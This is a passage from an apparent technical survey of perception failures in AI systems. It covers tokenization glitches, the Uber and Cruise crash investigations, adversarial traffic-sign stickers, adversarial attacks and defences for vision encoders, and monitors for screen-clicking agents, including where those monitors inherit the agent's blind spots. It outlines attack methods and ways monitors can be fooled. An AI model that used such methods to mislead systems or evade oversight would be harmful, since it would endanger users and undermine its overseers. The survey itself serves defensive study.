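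*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that a user could encounter by accident. A model correctly described a library of icons when the question contained "fort awesome", but described a game about building forts when it contained "fortawesome", which is a single token.

Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten models by asking each model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. On average, the models failed at least one of these tasks for 14.9% of their tokens. The share that causes trouble in ordinary use is probably much smaller, because a model may miscount the letters in a word that it otherwise handles well.

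For each glitch token, GlitchPatch looks for a sequence of other tokens that spells the same text and that the model handles better, then substitutes it before the model runs. This fixed 85.1% of the glitch tokens without changing the model or harming normal tokens. Since the text stayed the same, these failures came from what the model had learned about each glitch token, not from information lost in tokenization.

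Changing the tokenizer's rules for all inputs worked less well. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules that create glitch tokens, 6–10% of the normal tokens in two models began to fail. For instance, "Infrastructure" split into three pieces because the tokenizer could no longer form a piece needed to build it.

### How well models cope with unusual cuts

Models can often handle text that is split into tokens in ways that did not appear in their training. Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, found that stronger models were generally better at this, and that performance fell as the splits became less like the usual ones. But splitting words into single characters improved results on string and code tasks by up to 14%, and grouping digits from the right, as people do with thousands, improved arithmetic with large numbers by 33%. Tolerance of unusual splits also varies across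 languages, as the title of *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) indicates.

Unusual tokenizations have also weakened models' safety behaviour, according to earlier research that Steger and colleagues cite.

### Training on many cuts of the same text

If a model handles unusual cuts badly because they were missing from its training, a natural remedy is to add them. Steger and colleagues did this by cutting the training text at random into pieces already in the vocabulary. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on Language Game, a set of questions about the letters within words.

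After ordinary training, the model answered 94.0% of the questions correctly with the usual tokens, but only 64.2% when the test questions were cut into tokens at random places. After one version of randomized training, it scored 96.2% with the usual tokens and 95.6% with random cuts. When the researchers searched for the most harmful cuts, accuracy fell to 6.1% after ordinary training and to 69.6% after a version of randomized training. Running the model takes no more compute after randomized training.

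Questions about letters are a particularly hard test because changing how the text is cut into tokens directly affects the information they ask for. On six more general tests, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model without this training lost only 2–7 percentage points when the questions were cut into tokens at random. All these tests used correct spelling, so they don't measure how much the training would help with typing errors. Steger and colleagues have not yet tested the method on longer written answers.

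### Models that work from bytes

Another option is to remove the learned vocabulary and give the model the bytes that encode each character. A typing error then changes only a byte or two. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) compared byte-level models with versions of Llama 3.2 that use ordinary tokens. On text converted to capitals, a byte-level model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 39.7% and the Llama model 29.6%. TokSuite's byte-level model lost only 4% of its accuracy on English spelling and grammar errors, the least of the 14 models, although its overall average was ordinary.

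The main drawback of byte-level tokenization is that it produces longer sequences. The byte-level tokenizer in TokSuite used an average of 4.4 tokens per English word and 7.7 per Farsi word, while the other 13 tokenizers used between 1.1 and 1.8 per English word. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so a text with 3.5 times as many tokens requires about 12 times as many comparisons. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, argue that byte-level input moves the problem instead of solving it, because the model must then learn which bytes form a word.

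Some designs reduce this drawback. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes the Byte Latent Transformer, which groups bytes into patches of varying length and matches ordinary models at scale. The paper's own method keeps the usual tokenizer but builds each token's embedding from its bytes, so the model also receives the token's spelling.

Byte-level input does not help with every change. The byte-level model in TokSuite lost 53% of its accuracy on styled letters, about the average for all the models, because a bold "a" and a plain "a" have entirely different bytes. Byte-level input also cannot correct an extraction error, so the total in Li's spreadsheet would still reach the model as 1,000,000.

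## Road tests and accident investigations

Most of the tests so far ended with a wrong answer or a failed laboratory task. In a car, the perception component's output goes on to a tracker, a path predictor, a planner and the brakes, often with a human driver watching. Any of these can compensate for a perception error or make it worse.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, as well as eight radars and eleven cameras. The system reported no sensor faults. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds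 before impact, from about 107 metres away, and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

The system predicted an object's path from its tracking history, which listed its earlier positions, and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, the system usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an object classified as "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its tracking history, as if the object had just appeared.

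| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
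| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman's successive positions would have shown that she was moving steadily across the road, but the path predictor lost that history each time the system reclassified her. Just after each change, it could not distinguish her from a stationary object in the same place, although the sensors had recorded the difference. Even when a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the system still assumed that vehicles and bicycles would travel along the road.

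Even correctly labeling the person a pedestrian might not have been enough. The system did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only from a person's measured movement, and only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner prepared to steer around the woman, whom it treated as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, the car could no longer steer around her, and avoiding her required harder braking than the system allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second braking delay for such emergencies because it was worried about false alarms. When the delay ended, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but the car hit her at 39 mph.

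An earlier correct prediction could have let the car stop in time. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², increasing its braking by 5 m/s² each second. By a rough calculation, it would have needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph, a distance the car would cover in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The lidar first classified the woman as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, which left just enough time to stop.

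After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That version contained several changes, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the history alone would have helped.

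### The 2023 Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove another 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released a law firm's investigation of the company's response to the accident and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

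The car had tracked the woman correctly as she crossed the road. After the first collision its tracking became intermittent, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her. It detected something in the space ahead and began to brake, but slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. A human driver probably could not have braked that soon.

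The second movement had a different cause. The collision software used the object's last tracked position to work out which side of the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the lidars supplying this position detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact.

A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the side impact triggered a manoeuvre to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on to find a better place to stop.

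The system based this response on a wrong position for the woman. The class label had no effect, unlike in Tempe, because the collision software treated everything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the system briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

The car stopped because its wheel sensors detected that the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The system treated the accumulated mismatch as a fault and ordered an immediate stop 5.8 seconds after the impact. The car took another three seconds to come to rest. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

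Cruise recalled the software, which was running on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said the defect could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

Outsiders can check this account only in part. Exponent worked for Cruise and relied on its data. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash from the published files, describes the technical part as redacted, and the released version omits much of the detail about how the collision software works.

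### Altered traffic signs and cars that remember

Neither crash involved an attacker. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested deliberate attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the US. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported an attack that fooled a commercial car's sign recognition, but success on one car is weak evidence that an attack would work on others.

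Wang and colleagues reproduced three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from a detector. They computed each attack on two public detectors and put the resulting stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the other three recognised one each, so there were 30 combinations of attack, public detector, sign and car, and the researchers ran each three times.

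Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two worked in every run, and both targeted the same car's stop sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original studies reported when they transferred the attacks to other models. Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success for any one combination, but 84 failures in 90 runs show that these attacks generally did not work on commercial cars.

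Three of the four cars also kept a sign in memory until they had passed its position. The researchers placed a sign in view of a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. In every run, these three cars still responded as if the sign were there.

A sticker that hides a sign from such a car has to work during the whole approach, because a single detection is enough to store the sign. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack hides the sign in stretch i with probability fᵢ. If the stretches are independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

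f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m.

An attack that hides a sign with an 80% chance of success in each of five stretches has only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. Memory helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, because one false detection is enough. With a 20% chance in each of five stretches, that attack succeeds 67% of the time.

Averages over single frames can therefore be misleading. One of the attacks, computed with full access to the detector, hid a stop sign in almost every frame at 20–30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5–10 metres. Its average success rate was 57%, but its chance of hiding the sign from a car with memory, calculated with a version of this formula, was 6.6%.

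The formula probably exaggerates the protection somewhat. A miss in one stretch makes a miss in the next more likely, because the car has the same detector and the same sticker in front of it all the way. The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, which gives a car many more chances to detect the sign than it would have at normal road speeds. If storing a sign takes one second, a 30-metre approach has about 13 stretches at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. An attack with an 80% chance of working in each stretch would then succeed about 5% of the time at 5 mph and 60% at 30 mph.

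Memory can't be the main explanation for all the stickers' failures, because they never fooled the car without it and the only car they did fool had it. Wang and colleagues describe memory as one potential major factor. For the car without memory, the likelier explanation is that the stickers did not transfer to its detector. The tests measured only whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, so they do not show whether any car would have braked.

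### Driver-assistance cameras in poor visibility

Glare, fog and dust can hide much more than a sign, and for longer. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, relies only on cameras. In mid-2021, when Tesla began to phase out radar, it introduced software to detect when poor visibility was degrading the camera system.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

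If the monitor that checks visibility depends on the same cameras as the driving software, glare can both hide the vehicle ahead and prevent a timely warning, a common-cause miss. The monitor may still detect the glare, because a washed-out image can itself be evidence of it. Tesla has updated the visibility software, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

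In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, which could provide the basis for a recall, according to Transport Topics. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The agency has not concluded that radar would have prevented the crashes. The nine crashes also don't give a crash rate, because the distance driven in poor visibility is unknown and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

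### What passed the errors on and what contained them

Relying on one kind of sensor is a weakness in glare, but adding other kinds is not enough. Uber's car had three kinds, and its software combined their data to assign each object one class at a time. The path predictor then started over each time the class changed. If it had received the repeated changes as a sign of uncertainty, the car could have slowed until the object's path was clear. This would have caused more unnecessary braking, which Uber's one-second delay was meant to avoid.

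A separate system that could brake on its own would not have depended on Uber's predictions. The Volvo came with one, which had its own radar and camera, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real results might have been worse. After the crash, Uber solved both technical problems and left Volvo's system on.

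The human operator was meant to be the other safeguard in Tempe. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The supervising driver in a Tesla has a similar role, and a late warning leaves less time to intervene.

The Cruise car's wheel sensors could not identify a person, but they did not depend on the object tracker that had failed. Their signal came too late because the system used it to detect faults in the car, and a mismatch had to build up first.

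Memory helps when a system stores the right information for the right length of time. A car can safely remember a stop sign's position until it has passed the sign, because the sign doesn't move. A pedestrian's last position is out of date within a second, so a planner needs her movement as well. Memory can also preserve an error, as it did when the household robot stored a sticker's label in its map.

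### Causes and worst cases

An accident investigation can follow an error through a complete system, which a test of an encoder alone cannot do. Uber's logs recorded each class and each predicted path, so the system almost certainly discarded the woman's history. How much each failure contributed is harder to determine. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It treated the failure to classify the woman as a limitation that Uber should have expected and guarded against.

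Crashes are a biased sample of perception errors. If a tracker fills in a missed detection or a driver brakes in time, there is usually no accident to investigate. Crash reports can therefore show how an error led to a crash, but not what share of errors do.

Road tests reveal even less about what an attacker could achieve. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even if every trip had been crash-free, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that the crash rate in ordinary conditions was below about one in 17,000 trips. An attacker can deliberately create conditions that are rare or never occur naturally. Repeated drives past ordinary stop signs would not have revealed the weakness that Wang and colleagues exploited in one car. It recognised the unaltered stop sign in all three runs but missed it in all three with each of the two successful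 stickers.

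## Trials of repairs: sturdier encoders, second encoders and looking again

The defences described so far each deal with one kind of input, such as pasted words, patches or misspelt text. Developers can also change how a system takes in images in general, by retraining the encoder, adding a second one, doing without an encoder, or letting the agent inspect part of the picture again.

### Training an encoder to ignore small changes

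In adversarial training, a program attacks a network during training and corrects its response to each attack. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, applied this to CLIP's image encoder with a method called FARE. Let x be a training image, φ₀ the original encoder and φ the copy in training. For each image, the program searches for an altered version z, within the perturbation budget ε, whose embedding φ(z) is as far as possible from φ₀(x), the clean image's original embedding. It then adjusts φ to reduce that distance. The training therefore minimises

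L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² over all z within ε of x.

The clean image is one of the permitted values of z, so ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² cannot exceed L(x). When L(x) is small, the clean image keeps roughly its original embedding, and altered versions get roughly that embedding too. This is why Schlarmann and colleagues could put the new encoder into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the connector or the language model. FARE needs no labels, and two passes over a standard image collection took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

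A white-box attack that changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range cut the captioning score of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 115.5 to 3.1 when the model used its original encoder. With the FARE encoder, the score was 102.4 on clean images and 40.9 under attack. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make the model output each of six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks, on 25 images per sentence. The attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with FARE.

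The new encoder made the model worse at reading. Its accuracy on questions about text in clean images fell from 37.1% to 27.6%.

The training objective itself causes some loss of detail. Suppose two pictures differ by at most 2ε in every colour value. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, so training pulls its embedding towards the original embeddings of both pictures. That embedding can't be close to both if CLIP placed them far apart, so L can't be small for both pictures. When ε is 4/255, this applies to a mark up to 8 levels darker than its background on the 255-level scale. Training for sturdiness therefore pushes an encoder to give nearly the same embedding to pictures that differ only very faintly. Ordinary print has much more contrast, so something else must explain most of the loss in reading.

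FARE also can't be expected to repair CLIP's blind spots in ordinary pictures, because it is trained to copy CLIP's embeddings. If CLIP gives nearly the same embedding to a dog facing left and a dog facing right, FARE's training targets for the two pictures are nearly the same too.

### Sturdier encoders compared in 2026

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared FARE with AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder the same size as LLaVA's CLIP encoder. AdvXLCLIP-L's developers included attacks in its large-scale training on web images and captions, and did not require its embeddings to match CLIP's. Malik and colleagues trained a LLaVA model around AdvXLCLIP-L in the usual way.

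They also tried adversarial training on the full model. They computed each attack through the encoder, connector and language model together, then trained the connector and language model to answer correctly despite the attack.

The table shows average scores on two captioning tests and four question-answering tests. The attack had a budget of 8/255 and used several correct answers for each image, which makes it stronger than a single run.

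| Model | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with full-model training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Ordinary CLIP with full-model training | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |

The encoder trained robustly at large scale did better than FARE on both clean and attacked images. At 4/255, under a single attack run, its score on COCO captions fell only from 120.3 to 102.3, while FARE's fell from 108.7 to 67.2. (Malik and colleagues retrained FARE for larger images, so its scores differ from those of 2024.)

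Full-model training helped a little when the encoder was already sturdy. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, it gave no protection and made the model much worse on clean images. It worked best when the encoder stayed fixed, and adjusting the sturdy encoder as well lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. So for this kind of attack, the later parts of the model could not make up for a fragile encoder.

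Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's lower scores to the requirement that its embeddings stay close to CLIP's. That requirement probably limits FARE, but FARE also had far less adversarial training, and the comparison does not separate the two causes.

The choice of training data made a clearer difference. A larger encoder from the same family correctly answered 42.3% of questions about text in clean images, while a version with further adversarial training on labelled photographs of objects answered only 21.0%. Training on labels such as "tabby cat" does little to make an encoder preserve small print.

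Other researchers have added captions to the plug-in approach. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps FARE's target but also trains the encoder to match an attacked image more closely to its own caption than to the most similar wrong caption in the batch. It reports better results under attack than earlier plug-in methods on classification, captioning and question answering. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a million image-caption pairs from the web and finds that results improve steadily as more pairs are added, but it tests only classification.

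Another measure, which takes much less computing, is to add random noise to each image before the encoder processes it. In Malik and colleagues' tests with ordinary CLIP, this raised the similarity between an attacked image's features and those of the clean image from 0.53 to 0.71. The model's scores under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the sturdier models, even when the attacker allowed for noise in computing the attack. The noise did not protect against an attacker who knew the defence fully.

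### Sturdier encoders as tools for attackers

An attacker can also use a sturdy encoder as a surrogate. Mei and colleagues computed their encoder attack on CLIP and on FARE, then tried the altered images on several models. These are the COCO captioning scores, with a budget of 8/255 for the two LLaVA models and 16/255 for the others:

| Model under attack | No attack | Attack computed on CLIP | Attack computed on FARE |
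|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP | 115.5 | 3.7 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with FARE | 102.4 | 100.4 | 48.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 96.7 | 55.2 | 8.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 132.3 | 124.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 138.5 | 131.2 | 101.4 |

On the three models with other encoders, the attack computed on FARE did much more damage than the one computed on ordinary CLIP. Mei and colleagues argue that ordinary CLIP can be fooled by fragile changes that affect few other encoders. FARE filters out most of these, so the program has to find changes that alter the image's features more deeply, and those also affect other encoders.

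This doesn't mean that installing FARE makes a system easier to attack. The attack computed on CLIP hardly affected LLaVA with FARE, and even the attack computed on FARE left it with almost half its score. An attacker who knows that a product contains ordinary CLIP would still do better to compute the attack on CLIP. The danger is mainly to products that don't contain the sturdy encoder, because anyone can download a published one and use it to attack them, so a developer can't avoid the risk by declining to install one.

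The finding also rests on narrow evidence. The attack only disrupts captions, and its budget for the three other models was four times what FARE was trained to withstand.

### Adding an encoder with different blind spots

Making CLIP sturdier against attacks doesn't restore the details it drops from ordinary pictures. Tong and colleagues found pairs of images that CLIP barely distinguishes but DINOv2 separates, then tried adding DINOv2 as a second encoder.

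Their additive version gives the language model a weighted sum of the two encoders' features for each patch. With CLIP alone, an early LLaVA model got 5.5% of the pairs right in their MMVP test. With 75% DINOv2 and 25% CLIP, it got 18.7% right, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.8 to 75.8. With DINOv2 alone, the instruction-following score fell to 68.5. DINOv2 learned without captions, which probably makes its features harder for a language model to use.

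The interleaved version passes each encoder's output through its own connector and gives the language model both sets of tokens, alternating between them. Keeping the tokens separate preserves differences that a sum would hide if the two encoders' changes cancelled out. This version got 16.7% of the pairs right, with an instruction score of 82.8, but it doubled the number of image tokens.

The gain was much smaller on the better-trained LLaVA-1.5. Its MMVP score rose from 24.7% to 28.0%, which is five more pairs out of 150 and could be due to chance. Its instruction score fell by two points. The test also favours DINOv2, because Tong and colleagues chose the pairs partly because they were far apart in DINOv2's embeddings. A random sample of everyday questions might show less benefit.

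Some later models were built with two encoders, including OpenVLA, the robot model in many of the patch tests. Its failures in those tests suggest that two encoders offer little protection when the attacker can compute a pattern that disrupts the combined system.

### Doing without a separate encoder

A few models have no separate image encoder. They convert each patch of pixels almost directly into a token, and the language model interprets the tokens. In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two models they place in this group, Gemma 4 and Fuyu. They generated pages that each contained a five-character access code and trained a network to rebuild the page from a model's image tokens. A second program then tried to read the code from the rebuilt page.

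On 48 new pages, the programs recovered the exact code 42 times from Gemma 4's tokens and 46 times from Fuyu's. They never recovered the exact code from the tokens of three models with encoders (Qwen3-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-1.5), though they almost always found where the code was.

Recovery depended more on how finely the tokens sampled the page, especially from left to right, than on the number of tokens or the amount of data in them. When Zhou and colleagues averaged Gemma 4's tokens from a 12×22 grid down to 6×11, exact recovery fell from 21 of 24 pages to none. When they instead kept the grid but cut each token to less than a third of its length, which left a similar total amount of data, the programs still recovered 16 codes. With two coarser grids of equal token count, the programs read 30% of the characters from the one with more columns (6×22) and 20% from the other (12×11). Letters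 sit side by side in a line of text, so merging tokens along the line blurs them together.

The result is good evidence that fine detail reaches the language model in Gemma 4 and Fuyu, but weaker evidence that encoders destroy such detail. Qwen3-VL can read text in images, so its encoder must normally preserve what distinguishes one letter from another. The network that Zhou and colleagues trained learned from only 192 pages and may have failed to decode detail that was represented less directly. Zhou and colleagues also did not test whether models without encoders answer visual questions better or are harder to fool.

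The surviving detail creates a privacy risk. Companies often store a model's internal values to avoid repeating computation, and may pass them between servers. Someone who obtained these values could read a password or an address from a screenshot without having the screenshot. Adding noise or rounding the values did little to prevent this. Ordinary chatbot users cannot access these values, so developers can reduce the risk by protecting the stored values as carefully as the original images.

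### Cropping and zooming

An agent with a cropping tool can inspect part of an image again. *VLA-Thinker* (2026) describes a typical tool for a robot model. The model gives the tool an image number and the coordinates of a box, and receives an enlarged view of that region.

Suppose a page is 4,000 pixels wide and the system shrinks it to 1,000. A digit 12 pixels wide becomes 3 pixels wide, and an 8 may look the same as a 3. If the agent instead crops a region 1,000 pixels wide from the original, the digit stays 12 pixels wide. Two pages that the system could not tell apart at first may now get different representations, as with the enlarged checkerboard.

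The agent also has to base its answer on the crop, and several models trained to use such tools often don't. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested three of these models on questions about small objects in large images (*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, 2026). The models called the tool on more than 94% of questions, but access to the tool raised their accuracy by at most 3 points and sometimes lowered it.

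Zhao and colleagues then replaced each model's first crop with one that either contained the object in question or did not. Two models often described the new crop incorrectly. DeepEyes reported the object in 98.8% of the crops that lacked it. CodeV, which its developers had rewarded for cropping the right region, denied that the object was there in 87.9% of the crops that contained it.

The likely cause is that the models could answer many of their training questions without zooming. If a model gets the answer from the full image, it earns the same reward whether or not it uses the crop. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, the model's accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, and the share of irrelevant crops in which it reported the object rose from 51.7% to 100%.

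Their remedy is to train on questions for which the correct crop still helps. At intervals, they measure the model's accuracy with and without the right crop and keep a question only if

accuracy with crop − accuracy without crop ≥ δ,

where δ is a chosen minimum gain. As the model improves, questions that it no longer needs to zoom for drop out. The resulting model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, correctly judged whether the object was present in 94.5% of the substituted crops. Its accuracy on the small-object test was 90.1%, compared with 78.5% for the original model. Some of that gain may come from better use of the full image, because the training improves more than the cropping.

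### Looking again under attack

Zhao and colleagues didn't test images altered to fool the models, so their results don't show how well cropping works against an attacker. Enlarging a region changes the pixels the encoder receives, which might weaken an attack computed for the full image. But an attacker could compute an alteration that works across many crops, just as patch designers average over many views. And a clean crop wouldn't help a model that reports the expected object in almost any crop.

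Giving an agent more steps can help the attacker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which changes to less than 5% of a web page's pixels misled browsing agents in 67% of attempts. In some set-ups, the attack worked more often when the agent reviewed its own answers or explored several courses of action, because the altered content had more chances to influence it.

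Other models can also provide a second look. In *ORCA*, Yu, Jalaian and Bastian (2025) built a system in which a language model sends questions about an image's contents to four vision models, including the one under test. If their answers conflict, it sends follow-up questions for up to three rounds. The language model receives the text answers but not the image.

Yu and colleagues tested this with 900 questions about whether an object was present, using images altered to mislead vision models. The average accuracy for one attack was:

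| Model under test | Clean, alone | Clean, with ORCA | Attacked, alone | Attacked, with ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 52.1% | 92.3% | 50.4% | 85.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 87.3% | 93.0% | 79.4% | 79.8% |

The large gain for mPLUG-Owl is weak evidence of resistance to attacks, because that model was hardly better than guessing even on clean images. For Qwen-VL-Chat, ORCA's advantage of almost six points on clean images nearly disappeared under attack. On one of the three groups of questions, the combined system did slightly worse than Qwen-VL-Chat alone.

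The altered images were designed to transfer between models, so they may have misled several of ORCA's components at once. However, Yu and colleagues did not test an attack computed against ORCA as a whole, which could do more damage. ORCA was also about 33 times slower than a single model.

### Matching the repair to the blind spot

The gains below come from different tests, so their sizes are not comparable between rows, except for the first two.

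| Repair | Blind spot | Measured gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in adversarial training (FARE) | Small computed changes | Caption score under attack at 8/255: 1.1 to 13.0 | Clean caption score: 100.3 to 87.6; worse reading |
| Robust training at large scale | Small computed changes | Caption score under attack at 8/255: 1.1 to 41.6 | Clean caption score: 100.3 to 96.1; a new encoder and a model trained around it |
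| Second encoder, interleaved | Visual details that CLIP drops | MMVP: 5.5% to 16.7% in an early LLaVA, 24.7% to 28.0% in LLaVA-1.5 | A second encoder to run; often more image tokens |
| No separate encoder | Fine detail that an encoder might drop | Exact codes recovered from 42 and 46 of 48 pages, against none with encoders; effect on answers not measured | Stored tokens can reveal private text |
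| Cropping, with training to use it | Details too small in the full image | Small-object questions: 78.5% to 90.1% | Selected training questions; extra steps for each answer |
| Cross-checking with other models | Errors that the other models don't share | Accuracy under attack: 50.4% to 85.0% for a weak model, 79.4% to 79.8% for a stronger one | About 33 times slower |

A sturdier encoder may also make other repairs more effective, probably because it leaves more of the evidence intact. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning before an answer added more protection when the model was already robust, including under white-box attacks on images. Malik and colleagues found that warning a model in the prompt about possible alterations barely helped with ordinary CLIP but helped somewhat more with the sturdier models.

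## What the evidence implies for monitoring agents

Suppose again that the shopping agent misreads a price of $1,500 as $150 and clicks "buy" because the user's budget is $200. Whether a monitor stops the purchase depends mostly on where it gets its information about the price.

### Four sources of information for a monitor

| What the monitor receives | Blind spots it inherits | What it can still catch |
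|---|---|---|
| The agent's own description | Everything the agent missed, misread or left out | Dangerous intentions and contradictions in the description |
| The output of the agent's encoder | Whatever the encoder merged or misread | Details that the agent's language model failed to use |
| The same image, through a different encoder | Whatever the image lacks, and any weakness the two encoders share | Errors peculiar to the agent's encoder |
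| A separate source, such as page structure, another sensor or a payment record | None from the agent's image path, but the source has gaps of its own | Any fact that the source records correctly |

A monitor that receives only the description can't recover the missing zero, but it can still detect bad intentions. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part monitor for agents that click on screens. One part compares a crop of the clicked button with reference images of permitted and restricted buttons. The other compares the agent's written reasoning with examples of acceptable and dangerous intentions. In 20 scenarios, the buttons looked alike but had different purposes, such as sending a weekly status report or sending stolen access keys. The text part caught all of the dangerous clicks in these scenarios, while the image part caught none.

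In a test on 260 screenshots of professional software, the monitor's image part caught 83% of 780 clicks on the wrong element. The text part caught about a quarter of the rest, which raised the total to 87%. The monitor also blocked 11% of the correct clicks.

Liu and colleagues describe their monitor as operating outside the agent's perception. The monitor is a separate program, but its image encoder is a SigLIP model, from the same family as the encoders in many agents. They did not test the monitor on images designed to fool that encoder.

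A monitor that shares the agent's encoder can't recover a zero that the encoder lost. It may still catch errors that arise later, which Veikherman and colleagues estimated to be the majority in the models they tested.

Running the agent's own model again is a weaker check because it can repeat its errors. In a test reported in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models, including GPT-5.4, had to follow paths in pictures and list eight colours in order. Each model took the test three times and mostly failed on the same pictures. When two runs of a model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42–74% of cases, depending on the model.

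A monitor with a different encoder may detect the zero if it receives the original screenshot and not a copy that the agent's software has already shrunk. *SnapGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that receives only the raw screenshot, without the page's code or the user's request. The agent's account can't mislead such a monitor, but without the user's request, the monitor can't check whether a $1,500 purchase exceeds the budget.

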